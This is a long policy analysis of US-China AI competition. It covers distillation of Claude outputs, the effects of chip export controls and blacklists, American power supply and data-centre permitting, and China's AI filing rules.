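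Distilled text can't make up most of the training data. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V4. The exchanges could still matter a great deal in post-training, which needs much less data. DeepSeek, for example, noticeably improved V3's reasoning by training it on answers from R1, another of its own models.

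Answers from Claude could help teach a model to plan a long programming task, but they don't contain a design for sparse attention or a method for scheduling communication over slow links between chips. The agencies also say that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. The chip-hours behind that figure fit the size of the model, so they can't be understated. But the figure could leave out part of the cost of V3's abilities if DeepSeek got some of them from models that American companies had paid to develop.

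If there is a gap between ten months and the measured lag, distillation probably explains part of it. But a lab can't distil a model until it has access to it, so American labs that delay a public release also delay distillation.

Enforcement falls mainly on the American labs, which have to spot the practice among their customers. That looks difficult, since by Anthropic's figures the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, but the account holders used false identities to get around this. If model outputs have no copyright, American companies would have to rely mostly on their terms of service and fraud law, neither of which is easy to enforce in China.

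If the crackdown on distillation works, Chinese models should fall further behind, which would be the best available test of how much they depended on it. But ten weeks after the advisory, BIS also restricted the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether losing access to Claude's answers or to the chips caused it.

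## Have the controls slowed China or sped up its self-reliance?

The effect of the chip controls is also hard to separate from other causes. To measure it, we would have to compare China's AI industry with the one it would have had if China had remained free to buy any chip after October 2022, which nobody can observe.

Economists usually measure a policy's effect by comparing the people or places it covers with a similar group it didn't reach. That is hard to do here because the chip controls cover all of China, and the only other country with a comparable AI industry is the United States. The controls also didn't fully cut off access to chips, and Washington changed the terms almost every year. Smuggled and rented chips supplied about half of China's computing power in early 2026, and for much of the period the rules let Chinese companies buy H800 or H20 chips. ChatGPT also raised demand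 for chips everywhere within weeks of the first rule, which makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate.

People can easily read Moonshot's Kimi K3 as proof that the controls failed or that they worked. In July 2026 the model came within weeks of the American leaders on one index, but two days later Moonshot suspended new subscriptions. Neither event shows what Moonshot would have done with all the chips it wanted. It might have released K3 earlier, made a better model, or just kept accepting new subscribers.

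### Signs of delay

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has complained about chips, and David Feith, who supports the controls, notes in an essay for the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also described shortages in public. Their statements carry some weight because both companies are publicly traded and gain little by telling investors they can't get enough chips. But they could also use a shortage to excuse slow growth, and we can't tell from the complaints how much of the shortage comes from export controls and how much from a lack of money.

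Lack of money can't fully explain the chip shortfall at China's largest companies. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years. Half of that would buy 1.1 million H100s at the price Anthropic quoted, about $23,500 each. All Chinese companies together had lawfully bought the equivalent of 460,000 H100s by early 2026. Smaller labs such as Moonshot have much less to spend, and Beijing's own import limits account for some of the shortfall since mid-2025.

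Moonshot's shortage in July is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sudden surge in demand can overwhelm any company's servers, and American labs also have to compete for chips. K3's price is slightly better evidence. Moonshot charges 4.3 times as much per output token as DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro, although K3 uses only about twice as many parameters per token. A company with idle chips would have good reason to charge less to win customers. But K3 is the better model, so some customers may be willing to pay more for it.

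In November 2026 Reuters reported that Z.ai's next model was late, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost its rented chips. Z.ai's delay is weak evidence that the controls have slowed China, since labs miss their dates for many reasons. Moonshot's forecast is more useful because it links the expected delay directly to losing chips.

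A longer interval between releases matters even if each new model is as good as before. American labs keep improving while a Chinese lab prepares its next release, so its average lag is its lag at release plus half the interval. If the interval goes from six months to twelve, the average lag grows by three months. That is large compared with most estimates of the Chinese lag at release, which are between four and eight months. The longer interval is still a forecast, though, and Reuters relied on unnamed sources for it.

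### How the controls could backfire

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the opposite case in spring 2025 in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. Like the Internet Governance Project, ITIF argues that restrictions send Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers and cost American firms research money. It adds that the Chinese state also funds these suppliers and that their chips could eventually be good enough to sell abroad, so the United States would lose both a market and its leverage over China.

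Some of this has happened. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to almost nothing, and Huawei has more buyers than it can supply. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, concludes that the controls limit China's access in the short term but are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more united and urgent push for its own chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser, an analyst, told The Cipher Brief that this might be achievable for older components and packaging but was "not credible" for the chips that train AI models.

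ITIF's main example is Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC manufactured in 2019. American restrictions made Huawei move production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the 910B, which ITIF calls a slight improvement. That is impressive for a company that had lost its manufacturer, but slow by industry standards. Nvidia more than tripled its chips' processing performance between the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022.

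ITIF also cited analysts who expected Huawei's next chips to match the H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost. The Ascend 950, which came after those chips, is only about half as fast as the H100 at 8-bit operations. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

So far, the controls have increased demand for Chinese chips more than supply. Market share is a misleading measure here because Huawei's share rises if Nvidia leaves the market, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. Huawei also has a shortage of memory that new customers don't relieve.

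### What had already begun

China was spending heavily on chips long before the October 2022 controls. The central government set up chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* includes the 2024 fund in its timeline of the controls, but notes that it was the third round in a decade. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so only about 45 billion yuan (13%) of it is above the earlier trend.

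Two funds are weak evidence of a trend, and provinces and cities invest as well. Chris Miller of Tufts University, whom ITIF quotes, thinks all levels of Chinese government together have probably spent the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the US semiconductor subsidy law, virtually every year since 2014. This counts against ITIF's argument, because it means the 2022 controls didn't trigger most of the effort.

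But American restrictions didn't begin in 2022 either. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, contained three Chinese firms in 1997 and 345 in 2022, with a big increase in 2018. The department added Huawei in May 2019. The second fund and Huawei's move to Chinese factories may therefore be responses to American pressure other than the chip rule. The first fund is much harder to explain that way.

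China's dependence on American technology peaked even earlier, around 2009, and has declined since, according to *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026). The paper bases its measure on how often Chinese and American patents cite each other.

Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, looked for scientific phrases that 6.4 million Chinese patents share with earlier research papers, because citations in Chinese patents are patchy. Papers from China made up 1% of the matches in 2000 and 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China passed the United States in 2021, the year before the chip rule. By 2025, Chinese researchers had originated 46% of the ideas less than ten years old, and American researchers 12%.

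A shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor used a particular paper, and knowing the science doesn't give a country the machines it needs. By this measure, China already relies more on itself than on America in semiconductors, yet SMIC still can't get an extreme ultraviolet machine. Chen and Esposito's findings are a good reason to doubt that restricting scientific exchange will hold China back, but they have much less bearing on restricting chips and tools.

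The turn to open-weight models also has causes older than the controls. China's 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open collaboration, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 made open source part of national digital strategy. A chip shortage gives a lab another reason to publish its model, because users can then run it on their own hardware. But Meta released its Llama models openly even though it could buy any chip it could afford.

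Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied more open language-model code around American policy events. The increase is real, but it is weak evidence that the controls pushed Chinese labs towards openness. The researchers had to guess where developers were, so they counted all activity up to the 17th hour of the day as Chinese and everything later as American. If those hours are in universal time, which GitHub's public records use, the Chinese group includes most of the European working day and the morning in New York. Also, one of the four events they studied was the signing of the CHIPS Act, which is mainly a subsidy and didn't stop China from buying anything.

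Supporters of the controls say Beijing would have pursued its own chips whatever Washington did. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) summarises a CSIS report that compares chips to nuclear submarines. If America offered to sell submarines, the report argues, China would buy them, take them apart and build its own as fast as it could.

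When Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing discouraged them, so lifting the restriction did not bring back the Chinese market. Beijing may have protected Huawei even without the controls. Or it may have learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case the controls sped up China's self-reliance and selling chips again won't reverse that. Lawfare describes Washington's "seesawing" as potentially the worst of both worlds, because China gets American technology some of the time while American companies can't count on the sales.

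### What happened to blacklisted Chinese companies

The Entity List is easier to study than the chip controls because it names some Chinese companies and leaves out similar ones. Most of the good statistical evidence therefore comes from it.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found 182 sanctioned firms in a sample of about 28,000 Chinese companies that file patents. Their main estimate compares firms sanctioned between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned firms in the same sector with similar patenting records. After being sanctioned, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than expected. The drop was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often they were cited.

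The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Those without such partners showed no significant drop, and on some measures they patented more. Companies that already had many patents were also less affected, which suggests that putting the strongest Chinese firms on a list is unlikely to stop them.

The effects spread to companies that weren't sanctioned. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace which technologies build on others. Chinese firms that relied on technology from a sanctioned field patented less, while firms that supplied the ideas for such a field patented slightly more. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. Sanctioned firms and their downstream partners lost profits and innovated less, while firms further upstream became more productive and did more original research.

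If this carries over to AI, the controls should hurt the labs that need chips and encourage the companies that make memory, machines and materials in China. Huawei and SMIC would be affected both ways, because they gain customers when Nvidia can't sell to China but lose access to foreign memory and tools. It would therefore make little sense to look for one overall effect on "Chinese innovation".

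In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tracked the suppliers of blacklisted companies. The blacklisted companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign suppliers not covered by the American rules also sold more. For example, some Chinese chip companies bought machines from ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted the sales.

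However, a count of suppliers does not measure the quality of their components. A company that replaces a good American component with a poor Chinese one has the same number of suppliers as before.

This evidence is also limited because it mostly concerns sanctions imposed before October 2022. At that time, a blacklisted company could often buy a substitute from Europe or Japan. US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and allied limits on chipmaking tools now block many of those purchases. Patents also measure ideas rather than working factories. In January 2026, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa wrote in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there was still little evidence on how controls affected the finances of targeted foreign firms.

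Jaya Wen, an economist at Harvard Business School, has studied a 2007 American rule on goods with possible military uses, and she thinks that experience is a warning. According to *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026), restricting critical technologies can spur the breakthroughs that the restrictions are meant to prevent. Her research could well apply to some chip-making materials and simpler machines, but it is a less convincing guide to extreme ultraviolet lithography, where even Japan's experienced toolmakers have no machine to sell.

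### What the controls cost American companies

Crosignani and colleagues also measured the cost to American companies that supplied the blacklisted firms. When a Chinese customer was added to a blacklist, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5% over the next 20 trading days, relative to the return expected from overall market movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost $130 billion. Revenue later fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. The suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere over the next three years, and they also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because they feared breaking the rules by accident.

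The $130 billion figure comes from Crosignani and colleagues' study of additions to blacklists, which uses share-price data ending in 2022. It is good evidence that export controls can be expensive for American suppliers, but it doesn't show what the October 2022 rule cost Nvidia. Critics still often quote it as the cost of the chip controls. CEPA, another think tank, attributes it to "the new controls", and Lawfare attributes a loss of more than $150 billion to export controls on chips.

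Andreas Schumacher examined that rule in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares. He used transcripts of their calls with investors to identify which companies the controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after the controls. Spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and by 27% at the others.

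This doesn't mean that the controls helped. The 2022 rule hit the companies selling chips and tools for AI data centres just as demand for these surged, and they might have spent even more on research if they could also have sold to China. CSIS acknowledges this problem. Schumacher also used the members of the index in September 2024, so he would have missed any company that had done badly enough to drop out.

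His comparison for the 2019 Huawei listing is more useful because it mostly predates the AI boom. Research spending rose by about 30% in both groups over the following two years. This is compatible with the New York Fed paper, in which Crosignani and colleagues found lower revenue and fewer jobs but no significant fall in capital spending. Companies apparently absorbed the loss without cutting their long-term plans.

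The largest estimates of harm come from models of a much broader ban. According to ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), American companies sold $77 billion of chips of all kinds to China in 2024. The industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on research, so losing all those sales would cut research spending by $14 billion (77 × 0.177), about a quarter of the total. ITIF says this scenario is hypothetical. In its mildest scenario, American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales because of a blacklist, and research spending falls by only about $1 billion.

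The calculation assumes that American companies can't sell the chips to anyone else. That was roughly true for the blacklisted firms' suppliers, but it isn't true of AI chips in 2026, when customers are waiting to buy them. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of late 2026 was one and a half times what the whole American chip industry sold to China in 2024. If AI spending slows and Nvidia has chips left over, the loss of China will hurt much more.

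ITIF's own numbers also weaken the idea that banned sales mainly finance Chinese rivals. It expects Chinese companies to win only $9 billion of the $77 billion in the first year, and South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms to take most of the rest. But ITIF assumed that Washington wouldn't extend its rules to foreign products and based the split on 2022 market shares, so Chinese companies could win more.

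The consulting firm BCG (2020) predicted that the blacklist restrictions already in force would reduce American chip companies' share of the world market by eight percentage points in three to five years. Washington then tightened the restrictions, but American companies still had 50.4% of the market in 2024. For that to be an eight-point loss, they would have had to start above 58%. The AI boom probably hid some of the damage, but BCG's prediction of a rapid decline was wrong.

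Some of the harm to American companies doesn't appear in sales figures straight away. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) argues that companies competing there learn about new technologies and keep customers on American-built systems. Keeping those customers may matter more to Nvidia than the revenue, because every Chinese programmer who learns to write for Huawei's chips makes those chips more useful to other customers. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to other fields, which suggests that American companies expect to do less business there.

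China can retaliate too. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes its restrictions on exports of critical minerals. In 2023 China banned products made by Micron, an American memory maker, from critical infrastructure, and Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China.

### How long before a delay becomes a gain?

The controls could easily both slow China and speed up its self-reliance, leaving it with fewer chips this year but more of its own later. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes roughly this sequence, in which China loses access to essential tools now and American companies lose market share over time. Whether China ends up ahead depends on how much faster its chip industry grows because of the controls.

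A simple example shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose that without controls China would get ten units of computing power a year from foreign chips and one from its own, and that both would double every year. After t years its annual supply would be:

11 × 2ᵗ

Now suppose that a complete ban removes the foreign chips but makes Chinese production triple every year instead. The annual supply is then 3ᵗ, and the two are equal when:

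1.5ᵗ = 11, so t = ln 11 / ln 1.5 = 5.9 years

The ban leaves China with less for almost six years and with more after that. But if the ban only raises the yearly growth of Chinese production from 2 times to 2.2 times, China needs 25 years to reach the level it would have had without the ban. The real controls are leaky, so both the initial loss and the incentive to replace foreign chips are smaller than under the ban.

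Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI chips will nearly double in 2026. That is closer to the slow case than the fast one, but one year of growth during a memory shortage isn't enough to decide between them.

The two accounts make different predictions about the next few years:

| What to watch | If the controls mainly delay China | If they mainly build up a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output of restricted chips and memory | grows no faster than output of chips that the US doesn't restrict | grows clearly faster |
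| Lag of Chinese models after the labs lose rented chips | lengthens and stays longer | lengthens at first, then shrinks as labs move to Chinese chips |
| Chinese labs' choice when both governments allow Nvidia sales | they go back to Nvidia | they stay with Huawei |
| Huawei's AI chip sales outside China | remain small | take customers from Nvidia |
| Research spending at American chip companies when AI demand slows | keeps pace with that of unaffected companies | falls behind |

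The fairest test of the controls' effect is to compare restricted chips with unrestricted ones, because Beijing subsidises both and both draw on the same workers and economy. The test is imperfect because the government may move money from unrestricted chips to restricted ones, in which case rapid growth in AI chips would come partly at the expense of other Chinese chips.

Evidence that the controls slowed China also appears sooner than evidence that they sped up its self-reliance. A chip shortage affects a lab within months, while a new memory factory takes years, so the lack of a strong Chinese rival in 2026 doesn't refute the argument that the controls backfired. A change should show first in high-bandwidth memory. If CXMT's yield came close to SK Hynix's within a year or two, Huawei could supply the customers that the controls have sent it.

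## Do power supply and building permits favour China?

New memory factories take years to build, but China already has the power plants that a larger AI industry would need. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States roughly 200. A typical nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt, and by Wang's count China has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none. These numbers are the best evidence for the view that America's general legal order holds the country back.

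### Checking the gigawatts

Official statistics support Wang's comparison: China's generating capacity grew by about 1,960 GW between the end of 2020 and the end of October 2026. China Energy Portal's *2019 detailed electricity statistics* (2021) put capacity at just over 2,010 GW at the end of 2019, and its *2021 electricity & other energy statistics* list 191 GW added in 2020. Capacity had reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026).

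American capacity rose from 1,116 GW at the end of 2020 to 1,297 GW in April 2026, according to the *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. The increase was 182 GW, and China added about 11 times as much. A quarter of the American increase is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. The American total excludes small solar systems, mostly on rooftops, which had about 60 GW of capacity at the end of 2025.

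Capacity is the most that a plant can produce at one moment. The energy it produces over a year also depends on how much it runs:

energy = capacity × hours in the period × capacity factor

The capacity factor is a plant's actual output divided by what it would produce if it always ran at full power. It is low for solar farms, which produce nothing at night. Wind and solar made up about three-quarters of the growth in Chinese capacity in the year to October 2026. Chinese plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 full-power hours in the first ten months of 2026, a capacity factor of 33%. According to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, American plants generated 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, which gives a capacity factor of about 40%.

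China's advantage is smaller in energy than in capacity, but still very large. Its electricity consumption rose from 7.5 trillion kWh in 2020 (the Chinese government's website, gov.cn) to 10.4 trillion in 2025 (Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026)). That increase equals about two-thirds of US generation in 2025. In that year, Chinese consumption grew by about 500 billion kWh, while US generation grew by about 120 billion.

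American law is only one possible reason for the slow growth. Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record* shows that US generation was roughly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. Utilities therefore had little reason to build more plants. Construction picked up once demand did, under largely the same laws. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that developers added 53 GW in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, mostly solar and batteries.

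China has also built some of its new generating capacity before it is needed. Capacity grew by 10.9% in the year to October, while the output of larger power producers rose by 1.8% and the average plant ran for 214 fewer hours.

China's AI chips need very little of this electricity. If each of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China drew three kilowatts, which allows generously for cooling and inefficient chips, together they would need 5.4 GW. At its recent pace, China takes about two weeks to add enough power plants to supply that, even if the plants run only a third of the time. Building more power plants would therefore add almost nothing to Chinese AI until the country has more chips.

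American data centres put more strain on the grid than Chinese ones do. *The Weakest Link*, by the American advocacy group ARI, puts their 2024 consumption at 184 to 231 billion kWh, compared with 140 billion in China. These amounts were 4% to 5% of America's electricity and 1.4% of China's. ARI expects central planning to help China expand faster if it needs to.

### What an American data centre needs before it can run

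A developer needs a site, permits and electricity, and usually works on all three at once. Most of the durations below come from *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The construction range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

| Step | Time | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use approval | no reliable figure | law and local politics |
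| Full federal environmental review, where one applies | up to two years by statute, sometimes extended | law |
| State air permit for gas turbines | 11 days at one Texas site | law |
| Grid connection | one to three years; up to seven in northern Virginia | procedure, lines and equipment |
| Large transformers | more than two years on average, up to five | equipment and skilled labour |
| On-site gas power | one to two years; two to three or more for large turbines | equipment |
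| Construction up to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years | equipment, labour and power |

Cities or counties grant land-use approval, often after public hearings. It is hard to measure how long this takes because it mostly happens before companies announce their projects. Specialist firms often prepare several sites in parallel and sell the approved ones to technology companies. One operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that finding power is therefore a bigger bottleneck than land-use approval. That is plausible for a company that can choose among many sites, but it doesn't show how many projects fail at the approval stage.

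Federal environmental review applies if a project needs federal land, money or permits. Many private data centres mainly need state permits, which some states issue quickly. The operator of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, applied on 11 January 2025 to run ten gas turbines and received its permit on 22 January. In Indiana, Amazon and Anthropic's data centre went through air permitting during construction and had nearly 500 megawatts (MW) running within 18 months.

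The grid connection usually takes longest. The utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and often has to build new ones. New power plants also have to queue. Those above 20 MW faced a median wait of 30 months for approval in 2024 and another 35 months before they began operating.

This delay is partly legal and partly physical. Grid operators designed their procedures for a few big power plants, but now have to process applications from many small wind and solar farms. Speculative applications add to the delay. Industry insiders report that data centre developers withdraw two-thirds of their requests for power when they have to pay.

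Texas lets new power plants connect before the surrounding grid is ready and cuts their output when the lines are full. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Texan developers buy from the same equipment makers as everyone else, so different rules probably explain much of the gap.

Better rules won't relieve the shortage of transformers, which convert electricity between high and low voltages. Before the pandemic, the wait for a large one was about a year. Only one American company makes the steel they need, and it doesn't make enough. Turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold its output through 2028. Developers who can't wait are buying smaller turbines or fuel cells, which arrive within three or four months but cost much more to run.

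Lawsuits, which are central to Wang's theory, could be causing more delay than these figures suggest, because the figures cover only completed projects and leave out any that a lawsuit stopped.

### Why most AI data centres are still in America

In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China. Export controls keep the best chips out of China and the richest AI companies are American, so this gap doesn't prove that American permits are good. A better test is to compare the United States with other countries that can buy the same chips.

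Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100 MW data centre takes to go from approval to first operation in ten countries, averaging sites that wait for the grid with sites that start on their own gas power. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain needed 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Without on-site power, the American figure would be 30 months.

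But the American estimate assumes a site in a favourable state such as Texas. It also counts only the time after the developer has its main permits, so it leaves out the stage at which local law can most hinder a project. The ten countries don't include China. The study therefore shows that an approved American project moves fast by international standards, but not that it moves faster than a Chinese one.

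Delay is expensive because the chips earn so much. In the study's financial model, a 100 MW American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would reduce that by $543 million, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices doubled. An extra year's delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

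### Can cheap electricity make up for inefficient chips?

Chips and servers cost far more than the electricity they use. New Street Research, an investment firm that the Carnegie study cites, estimates that depreciation (the purchase price spread over the equipment's working life) costs about seven times as much per year as power. If electricity costs one unit and equipment seven, an American data centre pays eight units for a given amount of calculation, ignoring buildings and staff. For a Chinese data centre doing the same work, the cost is:

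cost = 7h + (r × p)

Here h is the hardware price per operation and r is the electricity used per operation, both relative to Nvidia's, and p is the price of electricity relative to the American price. Huawei's last generation of systems used about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's, so r is 2.3.

If Huawei's hardware cost the same per operation, h would be 1, and electricity would have to be 57% cheaper in China to make the total costs equal (1 ÷ 2.3 = 0.43). But by Epoch AI's figures for price and speed, Huawei's newest chip costs about 3.4 times as much as Nvidia's B300 per 4-bit operation. The table gives the Chinese cost as a percentage of the American one:

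| Chinese electricity price | Hardware costs the same per operation | Hardware costs 3.4 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the US | 116% | 326% |
| Half | 102% | 312% |
| Free | 88% | 298% |

Even if power were free in China, as Jensen Huang said it was, the savings would offset hardware costs at most 14% higher per operation, and Huawei's disadvantage is far larger. Cheap power could matter more for inference that depends mainly on memory speed, where Huawei's prices are more competitive.

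China benefits more from having plenty of electricity than from its low price. A data centre using Huawei systems would need 230 MW to match 100 MW of Nvidia systems. An American developer might wait years for the extra 130 MW, while in China it is a small addition to the grid. Abundant power therefore lets Chinese labs use every chip they can get, even if it uses power inefficiently.

### Speeding up construction, and who objects

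In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to exempt some data-centre projects from lengthy federal reviews and to look for suitable federal land, including military sites. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes that a single official coordinate construction across agencies, with the goal of building clusters of up to 5 GW. Anthropic argues that the administration could speed up construction without new powers from Congress.

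Building on federal land can take much of the decision away from a county council, but it also requires federal environmental review, so it saves time only if that review is short. The site still needs turbines or a grid connection.

A more promising idea is for data centres to use less grid power when demand peaks. Grids are built to meet the year's highest demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres could cut their grid use 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year, the United States and the European Union could accommodate another 110 GW of them. Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to need just over 100 GW by 2030. To cut their grid use, operators would have to use batteries or move work elsewhere, which is easier for training than for a service with users waiting.

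On-site gas power is already common, and about 30% of planned American data centres are expected to generate some of their own electricity. It usually costs more than grid power and is hard to scale up for sites that need several gigawatts. It also pollutes. A gas plant Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco.

Building data centres abroad would relieve some of the demand on American sites. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends working with Britain and Australia to get around American bottlenecks, and with the Gulf states under strict security conditions. But most of the allies in the Carnegie study build more slowly than the United States. The Emirates build faster, but in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres there. Foreign sites are most useful as extra capacity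 once the best American sites are taken.

That could happen sooner if more places reject data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, Political Wire reported. Capital B, a news outlet, reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

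Forty-one measures cover a tiny part of the country, and such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. But American developers have kept building quickly by choosing places where they face little opposition, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have also proposed bills to block new data centres. The votes also don't fit Wang's picture of lawyers obstructing builders very well, because faster courts wouldn't stop residents from voting against a project.

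Electricity customers have reason to worry about who pays for new lines and power plants. If a utility builds for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to cover the cost. Reforms can also shift costs to customers. In 2010, Britain adopted a connection rule like Texas's, but unlike Texas, it compensates power plants for switching off when lines are full, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year.

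Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest letting projects jump the queue if their developers pay for new generation and grid upgrades. They estimate that a developer who opened a 100 MW site a year earlier could spend up to $543 million on the grid and the neighbours without being worse off. That spending could settle a dispute over electricity bills, but it would do less for people who live next to the gas turbines.

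## Does regulating AI at home hand the lead to China?

American politicians and AI companies often say the country can't risk regulating AI with China so close behind. Abiri (2025) collects examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Ted Cruz warned against "European-style regulations", and OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of state laws risked "undermining America's leadership position".

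The argument works only if four things are true:

1. China won't put comparable limits on its own developers.
2. Rules slow American developers by enough to matter.
3. The American lead is so short that the delay could use it up.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

### What China requires of its developers

China began regulating AI before ChatGPT was released. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with a government registry within ten working days of launch. Rules on "deep synthesis", which cover generated text, images and voices, followed late that year. They require providers to check each user's identity, for example by phone number or ID card, before offering the service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The generative AI rules of July 2023 repeat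 the filing requirement and also require a security assessment and chatbot answers that reflect "core socialist values".

Filing is a formality for many algorithms, but Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, in 2024 that it works more like a licence for chatbots (*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). A company that wants to offer a model to the public sends the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the results of its own security tests, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens accounts for officials, who try out the model before release. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No one formally fails, but the repeated testing can take a long time.

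This second procedure does not appear in the published rules, which may be why experts disagree about it. Angela Zhang, a law professor, says companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators treat registration as a licence. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for services open to the public.

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) reports that in December the CAC put the total at "over 700". The rate of more than one approval a day in 2025 suggests that the procedure has become routine. But the government publishes only successful filings, so the total doesn't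 show how long companies waited or how many gave up.

The known waits vary a lot. Abiri writes that Baidu's ERNIE Bot spent about six months in its security assessment, but that most leading models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork had become standard.

A six-month wait in the US would use up most of the American lead, yet Chinese labs kept catching up despite facing such a wait. One reason is that China's procedure covers public services, not research, so a lab can train its next model while officials are still questioning the current one. Companies can also sell to businesses first, or launch abroad.

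Beijing also worries about slowing its companies. It dropped the requirements in the draft of the 2023 rules that every service have a licence and that answers be guaranteed true. Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and reduce its cost.

### Testing for politics and testing for danger

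Most of China's compulsory testing concerns what a model says. The technical document behind the filing procedure, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, comes from the government standards committee TC260 and includes guidance on answering questions about Chinese history and the political system. A draft listed 31 risks and required developers to reject any source of training text that was more than 5% illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. A later national standard repeats much of the document. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* notes that this standard is only a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because officials can delay a release.

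American safety laws address other dangers, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. A chatbot could pass every Chinese test question about history and still be able to help with both.

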